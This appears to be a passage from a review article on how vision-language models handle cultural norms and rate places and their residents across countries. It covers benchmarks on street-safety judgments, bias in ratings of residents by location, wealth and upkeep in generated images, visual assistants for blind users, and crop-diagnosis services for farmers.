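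The differences between countries don't seem to come from the pictures. Models did about 16 points better on the United States than on India with text, but only about 10 points better with pictures. The gap narrowed because switching from text to pictures lowered accuracy by about 15 points for the United States and Britain, but only 9 for India and 10 for Turkey. India's drop was smaller partly because the models' accuracy on it was already closer to chance with text.

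The test uses the same pictures for all 13 countries. The researchers did the checking themselves, and the four reviewers in their agreement study came from China and Germany. A picture that looks like quiet contentment to a German reviewer might look like coldness to a Kenyan or a Mexican.

### American and Chinese television

Still pictures can't show tone of voice or the order of events. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows, including *Friends* and the Chinese sitcom *iPartment*. Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each clip and judged whether the characters followed it. Three annotators from the relevant country then corrected its output.

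Annotators changed 18% to 26% of Gemini's entries for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. This suggests that Gemini understood Chinese television less well, but the Chinese annotators also disagreed more with one another, so some of their changes may have been differences of opinion. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items and only 14% of the Chinese ones.

For the final test, Varimalla and colleagues kept 542 items on which the annotators largely agreed. They gave seven open models the clip, a transcript and the norm, and asked whether the characters followed the norm. When the characters followed it, the odds of a correct answer were 1.57 times as high for American clips as for Chinese ones. If accuracy were 70% on the Chinese clips, for example, it would be about 79% on the American ones. The study found no clear difference for violations, which were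 less common.

The models received the norm in writing, so they didn't need to know it beforehand. They still had to understand the scene, and language may have been part of the difficulty. The researchers compared scores with and without the transcript for one model, InternVL3.5 8B. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for norms followed and norms broken.

| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
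|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

With video alone, the model did slightly better on the Chinese clips than on the American ones. It did better on the American clips only when it had the transcript. Varimalla and colleagues suggest that the Chinese transcripts, which speech-recognition software produced, may have been worse, or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture and posture. Neither explanation involves a shortage of Chinese images in the training data. The sitcoms *Friends* and *iPartment* may also be poor records of how Americans and Chinese people behave.

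### Pictures as the only cultural clue

The other tests name the country or make it obvious, but *Beyond Words* also tests models with a picture as the only clue. Three LLaVA models, with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters, answered World Values Survey questions under two conditions. In one, the prompt told the model to answer as someone from a named country. In the other, it showed a picture of, for example, local food or a landmark and asked the model to guess where it came from before answering. The researchers then scored how closely the distribution of answers matched the country's survey results, with 1 being a perfect match.

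Pictures worked about as well as names. For the 34B model, the match with Nigeria rose from 0.65 to 0.68 when a picture replaced the name, while the match with France fell from 0.73 to 0.72. No country's average changed by more than 0.03 for any model. But the researchers used only pictures whose country LLaVA had already recognised, so the picture may have given the model little information beyond the name. They report no results without a name or a picture, so it is hard to tell how much either improved the match.

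The researchers repeated the test with 107 family photographs from Dollar Street, comparing the two income groups on 15 topics for each of the three models. In 35 of these 45 comparisons, using photographs instead of country names helped more, or did less harm, for the high-income group than for the low-income group. The researchers conclude that the models align better with high-income countries.

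Although the photographs come from Dollar Street, the results are not evidence about poor households, because the study groups families by the World Bank's classification of their country. A poor Brazilian family therefore counts as high-income. India supplies 44 of the 64 photographs in the low-income group, and China supplies 24 of the 43 in the high-income group. The study also counted a photograph only if the right country was among the model's top two guesses, which removed the families the models found hardest to place. A useful test would show families at different incomes within one country and check whether the model attributes different values to them.

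### Whether skewed pictures are the cause

None of these studies varies where a model's original training pictures come from, so none can show that geographic skew causes the errors. NormViz-Train comes closest, but it adds pictures, written explanations and practice with the labels at once. Training on the explanations without the pictures would show how much the pictures contribute.

Several results point to causes other than skewed image data, such as gaps in the training text. Models failed at most NormViz pairs even when given a written description instead of a picture, and ValueGround's differences between countries were wider with text than with pictures. But models also did poorly on real photographs, so a visual cause remains possible. A direct test would train two assistants built on the same language model, one on English-captioned pictures and one on pictures from around the world,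 and compare their NormViz scores by country.

The tests also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Eighteen of the 21 models in the NormViz study are open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and newer versions have replaced the three commercial ones. Larger models may know many more norms, although size made little consistent difference among the small models tested.

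### Which norms a model should apply

A user might show an assistant a photograph of a parent hitting a child, taken in a country where most adults think physical punishment is necessary. The assistant could report that view, adopt it and treat the scene as good parenting, or apply the same standard to every country and say that hitting harms the child. The choice matters a great deal for some norms, though it makes no difference for many.

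| Picture | Report the local norm | Follow it | Hold to a common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift plate with four fish, Japan | Say that it would offend | Advise against giving it | Advise against giving it |
| A parent hitting a child, where most adults approve | Say that most adults there approve | Treat it as good parenting | Say that it harms the child |
| A same-sex couple kissing, where most people disapprove | Say that most people there disapprove | Label or hide the picture as offensive | Treat it like a picture of any couple |

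*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways for a model to accommodate different values. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents a range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, it takes on a particular perspective when asked. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as the population does, so if 60% of local adults approved of hitting a child, about 60% of the model's answers would express approval. Overton pluralism is close to reporting local norms, while the other two can amount to following them.

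The case for following local norms starts from the view that no single set of human values is correct and that AI systems should accommodate the differences (*Embracing Contradiction*, 2025). A company that applies one standard everywhere will probably apply its own. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a single doctrine would reproduce cultural hegemony on a large scale, but adds that pluralism needn't mean relativism.

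Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a common minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law that local majorities can't override. They would let models adapt to local conventions, such as date formats, and to real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give family duty, but no further, because they consider many widespread values harmful. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment necessary. Norms can be hard to identify from such figures, since the practice is far more common than the belief that it is necessary.

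One objection is that the minimum is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked externally. For example, facts can show whether a statement is accurate, whatever the majority believes.

That reply works better for the first photograph, where an accurate model can draw on evidence that hitting children harms them, than for the same-sex couple. Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no external check, yet their rule treats a value without one as a legitimate trade-off, provided that neither side violates the minimum. Respect for the rule of law doesn't settle the matter either, since 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that authorities apply rules predictably, and they don't ask models to endorse unjust laws, but neither point determines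 how a model should treat the couple. Protecting the couple seems to require a principle of equality or human rights, which their minimum doesn't include.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) examined whether cultural representation conflicts with human rights. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They gave five text models World Values Survey questions and had three models judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand 91% of people said never, compared with 23% in Tajikistan, so a model that followed local opinion would give very different answers in the two countries.

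They conclude that the models less aligned with Western values violated rights 2% to 4% more often, but the pattern is uneven. GPT-3.5, among the closest to Western views, had a violation rate of 13.9%, while Qwen, among the furthest, had 14.0%. The rate was 11.9% for GPT-4 and 15.6% for BLOOM, a multilingual model. Under the Southeast Asian rights declaration, GPT-3.5 did worse than both Qwen and BLOOM. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were also the judges, so they were partly grading themselves. The study shows that the two goals can conflict on particular questions, but it doesn't show that achieving one requires giving up much of the other.

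Describing local norms, rather than judging by them, avoids much of the dispute. A gay couple planning a trip may need to know how people at their destination would react to them, and an assistant can tell them without endorsing those reactions. But some systems have to act. A photo-sharing service must either show the couple's picture or hide it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues more generally that values should depend on context but that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, need a single standard.

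Following local norms also requires knowing them. In NormViz-Bench, GPT-5.2 and most of the other models were poor at recognising offensive behaviour even when told the country. A service that used such a model to enforce local norms would often enforce norms that local people don't hold.

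## Model ratings of neighbourhoods, countries and residents

Models can also rate places and their residents, for example by judging a street unsafe or a house poor. Urban planners are interested in such ratings because surveys of residents are slow and expensive. A model that rated poor places unfairly could affect how a city spends its money.

### Rating streets as safe or unsafe

Place Pulse 2.0 contains about 111,000 street-view pictures of 56 cities, taken between 2007 and 2012. Online volunteers saw two pictures at a time and chose which looked safer, livelier or wealthier, making nearly 1.2 million choices. TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed to rank players in multiplayer games, turns these choices into a score for each picture.

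Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, used the 1,530 pictures with at least 22 votes on safety, since scores based on fewer votes are unstable. They labelled the higher-scoring half "safe" and the rest "unsafe". In their 2026 revision, four models rated one picture at a time as "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gave three keywords as reasons. The prompt didn't name the city.

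They measured performance with the F1 score for safe scenes, which combines precision $P$ (the share of scenes called safe that have the "safe" label) and recall $R$ (the share of safe-labelled scenes that the model calls safe):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the average city's score, from 0 to 100, for 45 cities in the Global North and 11 in the Global South.

| Model | Scenes called unsafe | F1, North | F1, South | Gap |
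|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 71.2 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 73.8 | 51.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22.7% | 73.4 | 50.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 73.3 | 50.6 | 22.7 |

The gap grew to between 26 and 32 points when Beneduce and colleagues left out cities with fewer than 15 pictures, so small samples don't explain it.

### Why the gap is not simply prejudice

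The four models rated too few scenes unsafe, which is the opposite of the error that prejudice against poor places would produce. About 51% of the scenes are labelled unsafe, but the models rated only 5.5% to 24.9% unsafe. All four gave the same wrong answer on about 372 pictures, and about 370 of those were scenes labelled unsafe that the models rated safe.

This mistake lowers the F1 score most where safe scenes are rare. Suppose a model answers "safe" to every picture. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of scenes that are safe, $p$, so its score is

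$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The model scores 0.82 if 70% of a city's scenes are safe and 0.40 if 25% are. The gap is 42 points out of 100, although the model treats both cities identically.

The actual labels differ by nearly as much, with 56% of the Northern pictures and 24% of the Southern ones labelled safe. The always-safe rule would score an average of about 69 across the Northern cities and 36 across the Southern ones. That gap of about 34 points is larger than any of the four models' gaps. GPT-5.1 beats the rule by about 4 points in the North and 15 in the South, so its use of the pictures helped more in Southern cities. Mexico City also inflates the gap, because none of its 17 pictures is labelled safe and so no model can score above zero there. Leaving it out would reduce GPT-5.1's gap by about 5 points.

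Scenes that volunteers considered safe provide a better test of prejudice. GPT-5.1 called 97% of them safe in the average Northern city and 95% in the average Southern city, excluding Mexico City. The difference was also less than two points for the other three models. But only about 77 Southern pictures were labelled safe, so a modest prejudice could go undetected.

Beneduce and colleagues also report that all four models misjudged the same picture about equally often in the North (24.2% of pictures) and the South (24.4%). But nearly all of these joint errors involve unsafe-labelled scenes, which are more common in the South. As a share of those scenes, the errors come to about 54% in the North and 32% in the South. The models were therefore more likely to call a low-rated street unsafe if it was in the South. The most likely reason is that the volunteers gave Southern streets lower scores,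 so fewer of them were borderline cases. But the models may also have reacted to something else about these streets.

Not every model tends to answer "safe". The 13B version of LLaVA called 39% of scenes unsafe. Its overall F1 score was 66.1, compared with 65.4 for the 7B version, so the score barely reflects a very large difference in behaviour.

### Whose idea of safety

Place Pulse records how safe a street looks to volunteers, most of whom were from the Global North. Someone in Stockholm may find a São Paulo street threatening when its residents do not, and a model that agreed with the residents would then score lower. The selection of 11 cities in the Global South is also narrow, with seven in Latin America and none in South Asia.

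The volunteers only compared streets with each other and never said that any street was unsafe. The researchers then divided the scores at the middle, which made half of the pictures "unsafe" by definition. The models call too many scenes safe by that standard, but a person might reasonably consider four fifths of these streets safe enough.

A street's appearance is also a poor guide to crime. In *CityLens*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 17 vision-language models score street-view pictures on 13 visible features, such as greenery and pavements, then used the scores to predict local statistics. The best model's scores explained 59% of the variation in building height but only 11% in violent crime. Other features might predict crime better, but a "safe" rating based on a few pictures shouldn't be taken as a measure of danger.

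The keywords suggest which features the models associate with safety. GPT-5.1 often justified "safe" with words such as "residential", "well-maintained" and "greenery", and "unsafe" with "graffiti", "high walls", "barred windows" and "overhead wiring". High walls and overhead wires are ordinary in many cities of the Global South, and residents may see a wall as protection. A model that relied on these cues would judge all neighbourhoods by the standard of a tidy suburb. However, the model generates the keywords to explain its answer, and they may not reflect what determined it.

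Beneduce and colleagues then prompted the models to answer as different kinds of people. The table shows the share of scenes each model labelled unsafe under five of these prompts.

| Model | Male | Female | White | Black or African American | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 8.9% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini | 26.7% | 43.3% | 23.2% | 23.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 23.7% | 31.2% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 40.3% |
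| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 46.5% | 21.3% | 29.2% | 25.1% |

When the prompt didn't specify a viewer, every model's answers agreed more with its "male" answers than with its "female" ones, so the default isn't neutral between viewers. But Place Pulse has no separate ratings from these groups for the same pictures, so the shifts between viewers may reflect real differences in perception or only stereotypes. Some of the shifts are also unstable. LLaVA called 43.9% of scenes unsafe when prompted to answer as a Native American, but only 1% to 3% when the prompt also gave a gender and an age. None of the prompts asked for the view of someone who lives in the city shown.

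### Clustered errors on everyday photographs

*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoDecisions, a November 2026 benchmark whose two tasks are to classify images and to rate places and their residents from text alone.

The researchers tested six decision models, which give a probability for each answer on a list instead of writing text. Companies use such models to sort and grade material cheaply. Four are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14.

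One part of the first task uses 17,798 everyday photographs with 100 possible labels. The four open-weight models labelled between 62.8% and 64.4% of them correctly. A conventional classifier trained on the same collection scored 50.1%.

To find out whether errors cluster geographically, the researchers examined the pictures within 100 km of each of 2,000 points. They calculated how surprising the arrangement of right and wrong answers would be if errors fell at random, then subtracted the same score $S$ for shuffled answers:

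$$S_\Delta=S(\text{actual answers})-S(\text{shuffled answers})$$

The subtraction is necessary because a model that is nearly always wrong gets a high raw score wherever its errors fall. A corrected score of about 0 means no clustering. The conventional classifier scored 5.9. The four open-weight decision models made fewer errors but scored between 19.5 and 28.2, which means their errors were more concentrated in particular places.

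The score measures whether errors cluster but not where, and most of the photographs are from the United States, so the result doesn't show that the models do worse in poor places. Errors can also cluster because of what the pictures show. For example, one label is "alcatraz", and a model that had trouble recognising the prison would make many errors in San Francisco. Wongso and colleagues suggest that regional imbalances in web data may be responsible for the clustering, but they did not test this.

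For wildlife photographs, the decision models' errors were less clustered than the conventional classifier's in one collection and more clustered in another. In the second collection, Wongso and colleagues multiplied each species' probability by an estimate of how likely people are to observe it at that location. This raised accuracy by 25 to 27 points and lowered the clustering scores from between 34 and 54 to about 7. The method didn't help with everyday photographs, probably because location gives little indication of what they show.

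### Rating residents without seeing them

The rating task covers 2,000 inhabited places around the world and uses no pictures. A model receives a place's coordinates, its address, or both plus a list of nearby places. It rates the place from 0.0 to 9.9 on six measurable quantities, such as temperature and infant mortality, and the residents on five traits. The benchmark treats the traits as having no correct answer, so an unbiased model would give every place the same rating or ratings unrelated to local conditions.

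Wongso and colleagues calculate bias as

$$B=\rho\cdot \text{MAD}\cdot\alpha^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between a model's ratings and infant mortality, a proxy for poverty. MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $\alpha$ is the share of questions the model answers. A negative score means lower ratings for residents of poorer places. The table gives the scores when models received the most information about each place.

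| Model | Intelligence | Morality | Attractiveness | Likability | Work ethic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowLine-31B | −0.84 | −0.41 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.79 |
| Sieve-31B | −0.68 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| Jev-1.14 | −0.64 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| pplx-decider | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLiDE-27B | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

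Every score is negative, as were the scores when the models received only coordinates or only an address. On intelligence, the first three models were more biased than any of the older chat models Manvi and colleagues tested in 2024.

GPT-6 Luna's intelligence ratings tended to favour richer places, but the formula gives it a score close to zero, mainly because the ratings varied so little. In a smaller test with 500 addresses, its correlation was −0.62, its ratings differed from their mean by 0.10 points on average, and it answered 88% of the questions, so its score was −0.62 × 0.10 × 0.88² ≈ −0.05. Jev-1.14's correlation was −0.90, its average difference was 0.70 and it answered every question, so its score was −0.90 × 0.70 × 1² = −0.63. GPT-6 Luna rated nearly everyone about 5, and its small differences would hardly matter to a company that accepted any rating above 4, but could matter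 a great deal to one that ranked applicants' home towns.

Refusals also lower the score. If a model refused half of the questions but otherwise behaved the same, its score would fall to a quarter. The open-weight models had no option to refuse or to answer that a place reveals nothing about its residents' intelligence. Part of the result may therefore reflect what a model does when it has to give a number, though a system that uses these models as graders would also require one.

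The pattern mostly held when the wording of the question changed. Jev-1.14's correlation for intelligence stayed between −0.72 and −0.90 across five versions of the question. GPT-6 Luna's was also negative in nearly all versions, but it disappeared when the researchers gave addresses and reversed the scale, so that 0 meant the highest intelligence.

These ratings don't involve pictures, so a misread photograph can't explain them. Many current models are also trained on images, which might have had some influence on the ratings. But skewed image data isn't necessary for this kind of bias. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B were trained only on text, and they also had negative scores on all five traits in the 2024 results, although Llama 2's scores for intelligence and morality were close to zero.

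The open-weight decision models seem to have inherited most of their bias from the language models they were built on. One of those language models, Gemma-4-31B, already scored −0.73 on intelligence before it became a decision model. An assistant that recognises a street as Nigerian might apply the same associations to the people in the picture, and training it on more Nigerian photographs wouldn't necessarily remove them. Skewed images might still add to the bias, but a test without pictures cannot measure that effect.

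### Generated pictures scored for wealth and upkeep

Researchers also use vision-language models to judge generated images. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) generated 160,000 pictures with FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts asked for ten everyday subjects, such as a house, a car or a stove, in each of 16 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence (from "impoverished" to "luxury") and for maintenance (from "severely damaged" to "excellent").

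| Countries | Average affluence | Average maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| India, Nigeria and Colombia | 2.31 | 3.34 |
| Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom | 3.53 | 4.30 |

Incomes in these countries do differ, so a lower average for India isn't necessarily an error. Basu, Singh and colleagues argue that a country's pictures should cover the full range of conditions, and they measure variety with

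$$D=\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the ratings and $K$ is the number of possible ratings, here five. The result is 0 if every picture gets the same rating and 1 if all five ratings are equally common. For affluence and maintenance, the average country scored 0.36 and 0.38, about what two or three equally common ratings would give. India and Japan had the least variety on these two scales. The generators therefore present a narrow range of conditions in rich countries as well as poor ones, which fits the earlier finding that Stable Diffusion's pictures cover little of the variety in its training data.

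Gemini may share the bias it is supposed to measure. It could recognise a house as Indian and rate it as poorer for that reason. To check the ratings, the team had people in 14 of the 16 countries rate 40 pictures of their own country. Gemini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with theirs for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. The team couldn't find raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked that country's result, which was one of the three lowest.

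These correlations don't rule out bias, because they measure whether Gemini and people put pictures in a similar order. If Gemini rated every Indian picture half a point lower than Indian raters did, its correlation with them would stay the same. The average difference between Gemini's ratings and local people's would be more informative, but raters saw only pictures of their own country, and Indian and Japanese raters may mean different things by "moderate". The close agreement between Gemini's results and those of a second judge, Qwen2.5-VL, doesn't rule out bias either, because both models may have learned similar associations from the web.

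Two results suggest that the judge doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. The differences were smaller in FLUX.1's pictures, where a judge that marked down anything Indian would presumably have done the same. This is only moderate evidence because FLUX.1's average maintenance rating was 4.73, which left little room for differences. The pictures also differ in more concrete details. Gemini found dirt or gravel roads in 77% of the Nigerian car pictures and paved roads in 85% of the American ones. Its answers to such background questions matched crowd workers' 85% of the time.

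The generators probably make Nigeria look poorer than the United States, but the ratings can't show by how much. A useful check would be to have Gemini rate Dollar Street photographs of the homes of households with similar incomes in different countries. If Gemini rated the Indian homes lower than the European ones and local raters did not, at least part of the difference in ratings would come from Gemini.

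Local people can also notice faults that scales for wealth and upkeep miss. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh about generated pictures of their cultures. Participants said the models failed to depict local subjects, tended to treat dominant groups as the default, and repeated familiar stereotypes. The researchers describe the result as an outsider's view of South Asia. Gemini could give top marks to a picture of a spotless, expensive house that looks wrong to someone from Dhaka. Such a study can't show how common each fault is, but it doesn't depend on how another model represents the country.

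### How much the picture contributes

A model that rates a place from a picture may rely mainly on what it associates with the question or the place's name. *SDGBiasBench* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about health, infrastructure and education. Three 7B models chose among answers ranging from the least to the most favourable. They received the question alone, then with local statistics, with satellite and street-level pictures, or with both.

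Given only the question, each model had its own default answer. LLaVA-1.5 nearly always chose the most favourable answer about infrastructure, while Qwen2.5-VL chose the least favourable about half the time or more. The models therefore don't all tend to assume the worst, and replacing one with another could change a region's apparent needs. Once the models had local statistics, adding the pictures improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it.

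Lin and colleagues then gave less weight to the answers that a model favoured without seeing the picture. This raised accuracy from 28% to 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54% to 65% for Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that the pictures contained information the models had not been using. But the researchers tuned the method on similar questions, so some of the gain may come from correcting how often each model chose each answer. Both models are also small, and larger ones may make better use of pictures.

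*CityLens* reports a similar result. In one test, Liu and colleagues named the city and asked models to estimate statistics for one of its districts from pictures. Many estimates were close to the citywide average. A model that relies on a city's reputation in this way will overestimate incomes in poor districts and underestimate them in rich ones, even if it can tell the districts apart.

Researchers could measure the effect of a city's name by showing a model the same street photo several times and naming a different city each time, such as Lagos, Lima or Lyon. Any consistent change in the rating would have to come from the name. This test would not measure the effect of the training pictures, which none of these studies varied.

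## Evidence from assistants and agents in use

Benchmarks score a model against known answers, but people who rely on an assistant usually don't know the answer and may act on a wrong one. Blind people are often in this position, because many use phone apps to identify what is in front of the camera.

### What blind users report

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States, 25 of them totally blind and one with low vision. All used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text aloud and describes scenes. One participant, a native Khmer speaker, used it on a T-shirt with a picture of a crowned Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition. The app described the woman as an animal. The participant spotted the mistake because they knew none of their shirts had an animal on it.

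Other participants had trouble with text and products. Seeing AI couldn't read Korean for one, and for another it failed on the English half of a page with English and Arabic side by side. A third spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and then the app didn't recognise it. Missing language support and an incomplete product database probably explain these failures, so more balanced training pictures wouldn't fix them. The Apsara error may come from gaps in the training pictures, but a stylised print on creased fabric is also hard to recognise.

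These interviews took place in 2023, when only seven of the participants used Be My AI, a newer assistant built on GPT-4. They show that such failures happen to people who live in a rich country and have ties to other cultures, but they provide little evidence about blind people in Cambodia or Mexico.

Participants checked the apps' answers by touch, with a second app or by asking a sighted person. One rejected an app's answer about a shirt's colour because the material felt like a different shirt's. These checks work best on familiar things. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), more than half of the blind and low-vision participants said they rarely or never had a sighted person check captions of products. User complaints therefore probably undercount errors.

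### Cultural detail in captions

Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, surveyed 60 visually impaired people, recruited online from several countries that the paper doesn't list. Respondents rated cultural information in captions 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tended to prefer short captions, which leave less room for such information.

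The researchers then tested six models on 324 photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people who were not in the survey. They paid 165 annotators to look for pictures related to their own cultures and kept those that at least two people chose. The pictures cover 60 cultures. Annotators could search the existing questions and captions for keywords, so they were less likely to find objects that nobody had recognised before, which probably made the test easier.

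Raters judged captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate more than 90% of the time on a sample of 100 pictures, but they preferred captions in which people had included cultural details. The two models also confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, a mistake that could cost a blind traveller money.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 106 visually impaired people, again recruited across countries that the paper doesn't list. About 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it. Respondents reported misinformation as the most common problem, followed by language difficulties. Most didn't consider bias a major issue, but someone who can't see the pictures is unlikely to notice when an assistant describes their own culture less accurately than others.

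The evaluation covered 12 open models. On the 324 cultural pictures, the two best captioning models, Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, scored within about one point of their results on ordinary VizWiz pictures. But when the researchers read 100 captions, they found that about a third were accurate but left out important cultural details. One caption describes a South Korean 500-won coin as an elegant coin with a bird in flight, without saying what it is worth. The automatic score, which uses CLIP to compare captions with pictures, is evidently too high for vague captions.

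Language made a larger difference. The researchers translated 500 questions about VizWiz pictures into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 61.9% in English to 44.9% in the other languages. PaliGemma, a Google model, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%, partly because it often answered in English. The pictures were the same in every language, so their content can't explain the drops.

### Advice that depends on a picture

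*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a traveller's plan, such as buying a gift shown in a picture, would break a local norm. In one example, the user wants a housewarming present for a colleague in Iran who likes glass items, and the picture shows wine glasses. The text mentions neither wine nor alcohol, so the model has to recognise the problem from the picture.

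Qiu and colleagues wrote 321 such questions about 16 countries, including Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and France. Rephrasing the questions and translating them into local languages brought the total to 1,284. GPT-4o graded 21 models' answers on whether they recognised the norm (awareness), explained it (education), avoided recommending a violation (compliance) and gave useful advice (helpfulness). The table gives the English results for the larger of the test's two parts.

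| Model | Awareness | Education | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 37.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.1% | 2.9% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 2.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.9% | 0.0% | 25.6% |

The abstract of Qiu and colleagues' paper gives 37.73% as the best compliance score, but the detailed results list that figure as an education score. The best model gave unsafe advice about two times in five, and its compliance fell to 52.4% in local languages. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored as high as GPT-4o on compliance without recognising the norms. The researchers found that it often failed to recognise the picture and so made no specific suggestion.

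Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Saudi Arabia, Japan and Nigeria and worst on Mexico, France and Indonesia. That order doesn't match the geographic skew in image datasets, which contain far more pictures from France than from Nigeria.

The most effective remedy was fine-tuning on about 1,100 written examples, each with a scenario and a culturally careful answer. It raised GPT-4o's awareness from 20% to 80% and its compliance from 26% to 81%, but lowered its score on MMMU, a general test of multimodal understanding, by 5.6 points. Training the model to prefer good answers over bad ones raised compliance to only 47%, but lowered the MMMU score by only 1.1 points. Neither method improved two small open models much.

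The fine-tuning examples contained no pictures, so a shortage of images can't have been the main obstacle for GPT-4o. Examples about countries outside the test also produced large gains, which suggests that the model mostly learned to look for cultural problems and mention them. That habit is useful, but this test overstates its value because every question contains a violation. A model that warned about every gift would score well but annoy its users. Adding harmless pictures, as in the paired test of social norms described earlier, would show how often the fine-tuned model warns needlessly.

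### Farmers' photographs

Farming provides evidence from low-income settings on a much larger scale. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.16 million photographs that farmers had sent to FarmerChat, an advice service run by Digital Green. Almost all the photographs came from four countries. GPT-4o first checks whether a photograph is usable. Plantix, a diagnosis service that covers 81 crops, then names the crop and any disease or pest.

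| Country | Photographs | Rejected before diagnosis | Crop named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 452,995 | 20.2% | 66.3% |
| India | 389,597 | 45.0% | 29.9% |
| Kenya | 237,241 | 18.3% | 59.6% |
| Nigeria | 71,035 | 18.0% | 66.2% |

The last column gives the share of all photographs from each country for which the service named a crop, correctly or not. It named one less than half as often for Indian farmers as for Ethiopian farmers.

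The cause is uncertain. Indian farmers may send more unusable pictures, and Ganesh and colleagues have not yet measured how many usable ones the quality check rejects. The fixed list of crops may also miss more of what Indian farmers grow, since five crops account for 85% of the identified pictures from Ethiopia but only 45% of those from India. There is no comparison with farmers in rich countries.

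Ganesh and colleagues also trained replacement models on FarmerChat's own photographs. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, at naming crops from 73.3% to 94.7%. Without such training, GPT-5.4 scored 88.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 86.2%. This is good evidence that a small model trained on local pictures can match or beat a stronger general model. The advantage may be smaller than these scores suggest, because most of the answers counted as correct were chosen by a vote among five AI models, and fine-tuning taught the small model the crop names those five used. The test also covered only common crops. None of the replacement models was answering farmers' questions when the paper came out, so their effect on harvests is unknown.

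*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found high satisfaction. The main technical problems were slow responses, poor support for local languages and the work of assembling reliable farming information, so images may not be the main difficulty for such services.

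### An agent that explores streets

An agent chooses a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. *GeoAgent*, a benchmark by Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), places a model at one of 1,200 Google Street View locations in 100 cities, 46 of them in developed countries and 54 in developing ones. The model must work out where it is, and can take up to eight actions to turn, look up or down, or move along the street.

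The table compares the two groups. A positive number in the last column means the model named the right city more often in developed countries.

| Model | Extra average error in developing countries | City accuracy, developed minus developing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 792 km | −2.2 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 627 km | −5.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,045 km | −0.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,057 km | +4.6 points |
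| Llama 4 Scout | 864 km | +1.7 points |
| Geo-R1 7B | 1,194 km | +3.0 points |

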